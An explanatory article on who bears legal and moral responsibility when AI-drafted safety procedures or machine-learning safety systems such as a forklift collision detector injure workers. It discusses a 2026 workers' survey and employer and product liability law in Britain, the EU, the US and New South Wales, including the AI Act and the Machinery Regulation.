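A September 2026 survey by TRADESAFE, which sells safety equipment, asked 514 American workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades about responsibility for errors in safety documents written with AI. Only 18% said their workplace had a formal policy on who is accountable for such errors, according to Human Resources Director's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026). EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) reports that the other 82% have no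 such policy, but some of them may have one without knowing it.

TRADESAFE also gave respondents a scenario in which a mistake in a safety procedure led to a serious injury. It randomly varied whether a person had written the procedure, AI had drafted it and a person had reviewed it, or AI had drafted it without review.

| Who wrote the procedure | Share who blamed company leaders or the safety department |
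|---|---|
| A person | 49% |
| AI, with a review | 39% |
| AI, without a review | 56% |

The 56% who blamed those in charge for the unreviewed draft were split evenly between leaders and the safety department, and only 9% blamed the employee who handled the document. If the three groups were about the same size, each had roughly 170 people, and chance could easily produce a difference of up to 10 points between two of them. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that leaving out the review increases blame for those in charge (56% compared with 39%), but it can't show that people judge an unreviewed AI draft more harshly than a human one.

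These answers don't contradict Elish, because the workers were judging an imaginary accident. After a real one, managers, investigators and courts assign blame, and they may see it differently. The lower figure for reviewed drafts could also fit her argument. If some of the blame moved from the company's leaders to the person who reviewed the draft, a reviewer with three minutes for each document is in much the same position as the forklift driver.

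Company leaders may also be wrong about whether anyone checks AI-drafted documents. Among leaders, 74% said that someone independently reviewed these documents before use, compared with 36% of frontline workers and 23% of safety professionals. The respondents did not all work for the same companies, so the leaders may have come from more careful ones. But safety professionals would normally do the reviewing, so the 51-point gap between them and the leaders suggests that some leaders are relying on reviews that don't happen.

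Occupational Health & Safety's *Survey Finds Errors in AI-Generated Safety Procedures* (2026) also reports that 36% of respondents had seen an AI-generated safety document with an error such as a missing step, and 20% had seen a bad outcome that they linked to one. These figures are less alarming than they sound, because the most common bad outcome was a near miss (11%), and only 3% had seen a serious injury, or about 15 people if TRADESAFE put the question to everyone. Nobody checked whether the document caused the injury, and documents written by people contain errors too. TRADESAFE also benefits when employers take safety procedures more seriously, because its products are part of many of them.

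### A duty the employer can't hand over

The law deals with much of the responsibility gap by not making liability depend on who could have foreseen the machine's output. In Britain, the leading case is *Wilsons and Clyde Coal v English* (1938). A miner named English was leaving the pit at the end of his shift when somebody started the haulage machinery, which crushed him. He argued that the company should have had a system for stopping the machinery while miners were passing through. The company replied that it had left such matters to a qualified manager.

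The law at the time barred mine owners from taking part in technical management unless they were qualified, so the company had to leave the work to someone who understood it. The House of Lords still held the company responsible. An employer has a personal duty to take reasonable care for its workers' safety, including by providing competent staff, adequate equipment and a safe system of work. Lawyers call this duty non-delegable, which means the employer can give the task to someone else but remains liable if that person does it carelessly.

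An employer that buys a learned brake is in a similar position to the coal company, because it relies on expertise it lacks. It can't escape liability by showing it left the decision to a good supplier's software, any more than the coal company could by pointing to its manager. If the employer ran the trucks too fast, ignored reports of near misses or never trained the drivers, the packer has a claim against it, whether or not anyone can explain the detector's score.

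The duty still requires only reasonable care. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), a fragment of metal from a faulty tool flew into a worker's eye. The employer had bought the tool from a reputable supplier and could not have discovered the fault, so the House of Lords held that the employer was not liable. Parliament changed this with the Employer's Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969. If a defect in the employer's equipment injures a worker, and the defect is somebody else's fault, the law now treats the employer as negligent too. The worker doesn't have to identify who was at fault.

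Suppose the forklift's supplier carelessly trained the detector only on images of people standing up. Under the 1969 Act, the packer can claim from his employer, which can then try to recover the money from the supplier. British employers must carry insurance for such claims, so the packer should be paid even if the employer has gone out of business. But he still has to show that somebody was at fault. If the detector missed him because of the pattern on his jacket, and neither the supplier nor the employer was careless, he may have no claim in negligence against anyone, which is roughly all that remains of the responsibility gap in British law.

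Directive 89/391, the main EU law on safety at work, similarly makes the employer responsible for workers' safety in every aspect of their work. Hiring outside experts doesn't remove this responsibility, and neither do workers' own safety duties, so a driver's slow reaction doesn't excuse the employer. However, the Directive lets countries limit the employer's responsibility for unusual and unforeseeable events beyond the employer's control. An employer might try to use such an exception when a machine learning system makes a strange mistake, but the argument would be weak if the employer knew when it bought the system that nobody could predict all of its mistakes.

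Many countries compensate injured workers without deciding who was at fault. In most American states, for example, workers' compensation pays for medical treatment and part of the lost wages, and in return workers generally can't sue their employer. United Nations University's *Who Is Responsible for Workplace Injuries in the New and Dynamic Frontier* argues that AI makes it less clear whether employers or developers are liable, and proposes a fund to which companies that use automation would contribute. For an injury such as a crushed foot, no-fault compensation already does most of what the fund would do. The fund would be more useful to people these schemes don't cover, such as some self-employed drivers.

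None of this settles who is morally to blame. The law can make a company pay for injuries even if everyone there behaved well, because it is fair for those who profit from the trucks to bear the cost. The packer can't learn from an insurer's payment whether his manager ignored a warning. Because insurance spreads the cost, a careless manager may never personally lose anything.

### What the packer can claim from the supplier

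The packer may also have a claim against the company that made the truck or its software. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will replace the 1985 rules for such claims. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It will apply to products that go on sale or into use after that date, so a truck sold in 2025 stays under the old rules.

Under both directives, a manufacturer is liable for injuries that its defective products cause, even if the manufacturer was not careless. This matters for learned systems because the injured person doesn't have to show what the developers should have foreseen. A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires.

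The 1985 Directive left it unclear whether software was a product. The new one expressly covers software, including AI, whether built into a machine or supplied online. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. A manufacturer normally has a defence if the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product, but this defence fails if the defect came from an update under its control or from the lack of a necessary safety update. The supplier of the forklift's detector would therefore remain liable if an update made the brake worse.

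Opacity creates a problem of proof. The packer has to show that the detector was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but the supplier has the training data, the tests and the engineers. The new Directive helps him in several ways:

- If his claim is plausible, a court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence. If the supplier refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective.
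- The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If the case is so technically complex that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, he needs to show only that a defect is likely, or that it is likely to have caused the injury. The court must then presume whichever of these he could not prove.

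The supplier can try to disprove any of these presumptions. The Directive's preamble adds that a person claiming against the maker of an AI system need not explain how the system's features make proof difficult. So the packer could succeed without anyone knowing why the detector scored him 0.03. He might show that the truck drove straight at him in good light and that the same detector missed 15 of 100 crouching people in a new test.

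Even under the Directive, manufacturers can escape liability if the best available scientific knowledge could not have revealed the defect, unless a country has removed this defence. The supplier might argue that nobody could have known about the pattern on the jacket. The packer could reply that testing that jacket with existing methods would have revealed the problem, because the defence depends on what could have been discovered, not on what the supplier tested. Courts have yet to decide how this defence applies to learned systems.

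The Directive also covers only certain kinds of damage, mainly death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to private property. A driver who is sent home because a fatigue camera wrongly flagged her can't use the Directive to recover her wages. It is less clear how the Directive would apply if a language model left a step out of a procedure for entering tanks. The model is software and therefore a product, but the preamble says that information is not a product, and a supplier would probably argue that the missing step is information.

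The law can treat an employer as a manufacturer. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it into use takes on the maker's liability. A depot that retrains its forklifts' detector on its own images could fall under this rule.

### What the AI Act requires of employers

Liability rules mostly apply after somebody has been hurt. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is meant to prevent harm by setting requirements for "high-risk" systems. A system can count as high-risk because the Act lists its use as sensitive, or because it is part of a product that other EU laws regulate, such as a lift.

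The list includes software that manages workers by assigning tasks according to their behaviour or traits, monitoring and evaluating their performance and behaviour, or making decisions about promotion or dismissal. A fatigue camera probably counts if the employer uses its alarms to judge drivers. (The Act bans most systems that infer workers' emotions, but its preamble says that fatigue is not an emotion.) A model that ranks companies for inspection seems to fall outside the list, because it assesses workplaces rather than individual workers.

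Three articles matter most here:

- Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it.
- Article 26 requires employers to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. They must also tell workers and their representatives before they start using a high-risk system at work.
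- Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an employer or other organisation uses a system on the list to make a decision that significantly affects them, if they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 doesn't require anyone to explain a network's calculations. A trucking company could tell a suspended driver that three alarms led to her suspension and that a manager confirmed it without watching the clips. That would give her something to challenge. (Whether oversight of the kind that Article 14 describes actually catches errors is a different matter, and the evidence on automation bias is discouraging.)

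Employers don't have to follow most of these rules yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but in July the EU adopted an amendment postponing the main requirements for listed uses to 2 December 2027. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to the lack of finished standards and national authorities. The delay covers Articles 14 and 26. The amendment doesn't mention Article 86, the right to an explanation, but that right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems are also postponed, so a worker may struggle to use it before December 2027. Until then, a driver may be able to rely on EU data protection law, which already gives people some rights over important decisions made entirely by software.

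Even after that date, many systems will be exempt from the requirements. If a supplier has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. A supplier could therefore sell a 2027 fatigue camera for years without following rules that would apply to a safer 2028 model. Suppliers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

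The amendment also weakened a duty that already applied to all employers who use AI. They previously had to make sure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about it. Now they have to take measures to support their staff's knowledge, but the law explicitly exempts them from guaranteeing any particular level.

### Why the forklift's brake left the AI Act's main rules

The AI Act's high-risk requirements used to apply directly to AI in machinery, among other products. An amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, removed machinery from that group. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and made the Machinery Regulation the main law for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028.

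| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | Deadline for putting the new Product Liability Directive into national law |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's main requirements begin to apply to listed uses, such as managing workers |
| 2 August 2028 | Equivalent requirements for high-risk AI in machinery must apply under the Machinery Regulation |

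Lawmakers did this because the two laws might overlap. A forklift maker could have had to assess its detector under the AI Act and then the whole truck, including the detector, under the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows European work on occupational risks, expects manufacturers will now avoid this double assessment.

Ståhl and Romani object that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication. The amendment's preamble supports them. It says that the AI Act adds to product laws "without duplicating them", and lists provisions that let companies combine the two sets of risk and quality checks. It also says only that applying both laws to machinery "might lead to overlaps", not that it will.

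Their main objection is that workers have less protection until the new requirements arrive. They point out that AI Act standards, which manufacturers may use in the meantime, can explain how to meet a legal requirement but can't create one. But the amendment took away less existing protection than this may suggest. Forklift makers did not yet have to follow the AI Act's high-risk rules, which were due to apply to products in August 2027. The amendment postponed them to August 2028 even for products that remain under the Act's main rules. If the Commission meets its deadline, removing machinery from those rules will therefore cause no further delay.

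The greater danger is that the Commission finishes late or weakens the requirements. If it is late, the AI Act's rules don't automatically apply to machinery again. The amendment lists the parts of the AI Act that the new requirements must reflect, including those on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and reporting serious incidents, but it leaves out Article 26, which sets out what employers must do. So nobody has to carry over the duty to assign oversight to trained people with enough authority, and workers could permanently lose that protection for machinery. Directive 89/391 partly fills this gap, because it already requires employers to train workers and consult them about new technology.

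A brake for avoiding collisions should still count as a safety component under the amended definition, which covers components whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people, or whose failure would endanger them. Software that only improves convenience or efficiency does not qualify unless its failure would be dangerous. Ståhl and Romani fear that narrowing the definition further could exclude systems such as AI-assisted braking.

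### Does a frozen detector count as "self-evolving"?

Ståhl and Romani say that the Machinery Regulation has no AI-specific obligations equivalent to those in the AI Act. But it does have rules for some learned systems, and these rules apply from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can check and certify most machines themselves, but an independent body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in.

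The Regulation also requires that a self-evolving machine can't go beyond its defined task and space, and that people can always correct it to keep it safe. The system must record data about its safety decisions, and these records must be kept for a year. They would supply part of what was missing in Ståhl and Romani's story. But they are meant to let manufacturers show national authorities that the machine complies, and the Regulation doesn't give the driver or a safety representative a right to see them.

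Whether a detector needs independent assessment depends largely on the word "self-evolving", which the Regulation doesn't define. A detector that keeps learning in the warehouse clearly qualifies. A supplier that freezes its detector before selling it could argue that it no longer evolves and so doesn't need the assessment. An authority could reply that the detector's behaviour came from machine learning, and that the Regulation's preamble bases the stricter treatment on features such as opacity and dependence on data, which a frozen network still has.

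If the supplier won this argument, a frozen detector could also avoid the AI Act requirements due in August 2028. Those requirements will cover only high-risk systems, and the Act treats a safety component as high-risk only if the product needs an independent assessment. A frozen model's test results remain valid, which is some reason to regulate it less strictly. But a frozen detector can still miss everyone who crouches, and a supplier that assesses its own product may never test for that.

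### Britain and the United States

Britain has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Employers' duties come mainly from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which covers a braking system that uses machine learning in the same way as a mechanical one. Breaching these duties is a crime even if nobody is hurt. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Opacity is a problem for an employer whose trucks rely on a detector that misses a worker, because being unable to explain the failure does not prove that slowing the trucks was not reasonably practicable.

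An injured worker who sues has a harder task than a prosecutor. Since 2013, an employer's breach of a safety regulation has generally not been enough for a worker to claim damages, so the worker has to prove negligence. British product liability law still follows the EU's 1985 Directive and lacks the EU's new rules on software and proof. A packer in Birmingham may therefore find it much harder than one in Berlin to win a case against the maker of the same truck.

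American employers must keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious injury. To enforce this general duty, OSHA must show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that there was a practical way to reduce it. The responsibility gap can reappear here, because a learned system may fail in a way nobody has recognised. Workers are better protected once somebody reports the failure, because the company can hardly deny knowing about the hazard after drivers have told their manager that the brake misses people who crouch.

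American trade bodies do not generally suggest that software changes who is responsible. "AI may save time, but it does not transfer responsibility," an official says in the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AI Safety Still Needs Human Review* (2026). Regulators outside workplace safety have taken the same position. SafetyNow's *When AI Writes The Safety Policy, Who Owns The Mistake?* reports that in April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration sent a warning letter to a drug manufacturer, Purolea Cosmetics Lab, partly because it had used AI to write procedures and production records without checking them properly. The case concerned the quality of medicines, but the reasoning would apply equally to a procedure for entering a tank.

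### A law on digital work systems in New South Wales

New South Wales is the first Australian state to write AI into its safety law. Its Act received assent on 18 February 2026, according to SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*. The Act requires businesses to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that their use of "digital work systems" doesn't put workers' health and safety at risk.

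The definition in NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026) covers any "algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". It would include both a brake controlled by machine learning and a heat alarm that follows a fixed temperature rule. This avoids disputes like the one over the term "self-evolving", though employers complain that the definition is too broad.

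Businesses must also consider whether software that allocates work leads to excessive workloads, unreasonable performance targets, excessive surveillance or unlawful discrimination. *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*, by the law firm Mallesons, reports that many commentators think the existing duty already covered such systems. The government wanted to remove any doubt. The minister who guided the bill through the lower house said that if a business delegates a task to an algorithm and it causes harm, "managers are responsible for the human impact".

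The more significant change will let outsiders inspect the systems. A union official with a safety entry permit who suspects a breach of the law can require a business to help inspect a relevant digital system, after giving between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to A$66,770. An official would have little chance of learning why a network gave a particular score, but could look for the threshold, the log of near misses and any tests on people who crouch. A driver would need those records to show that the brake had failed.

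Business groups worry that officials will see payroll files and workers' personal information. Parliament made the power subject to guidelines, and most of the Act, including the new duties, can't take effect until the regulator publishes those guidelines. SafeWork NSW is consulting selected groups first and then the public. The state's opposition parties have promised to repeal the changes if they win the next election. In October 2026, a national safety review recommended new protections from AI and workplace surveillance, according to the ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026). If Australia's model safety laws start to cover the same matters, the state's minister will have to review the Act again.
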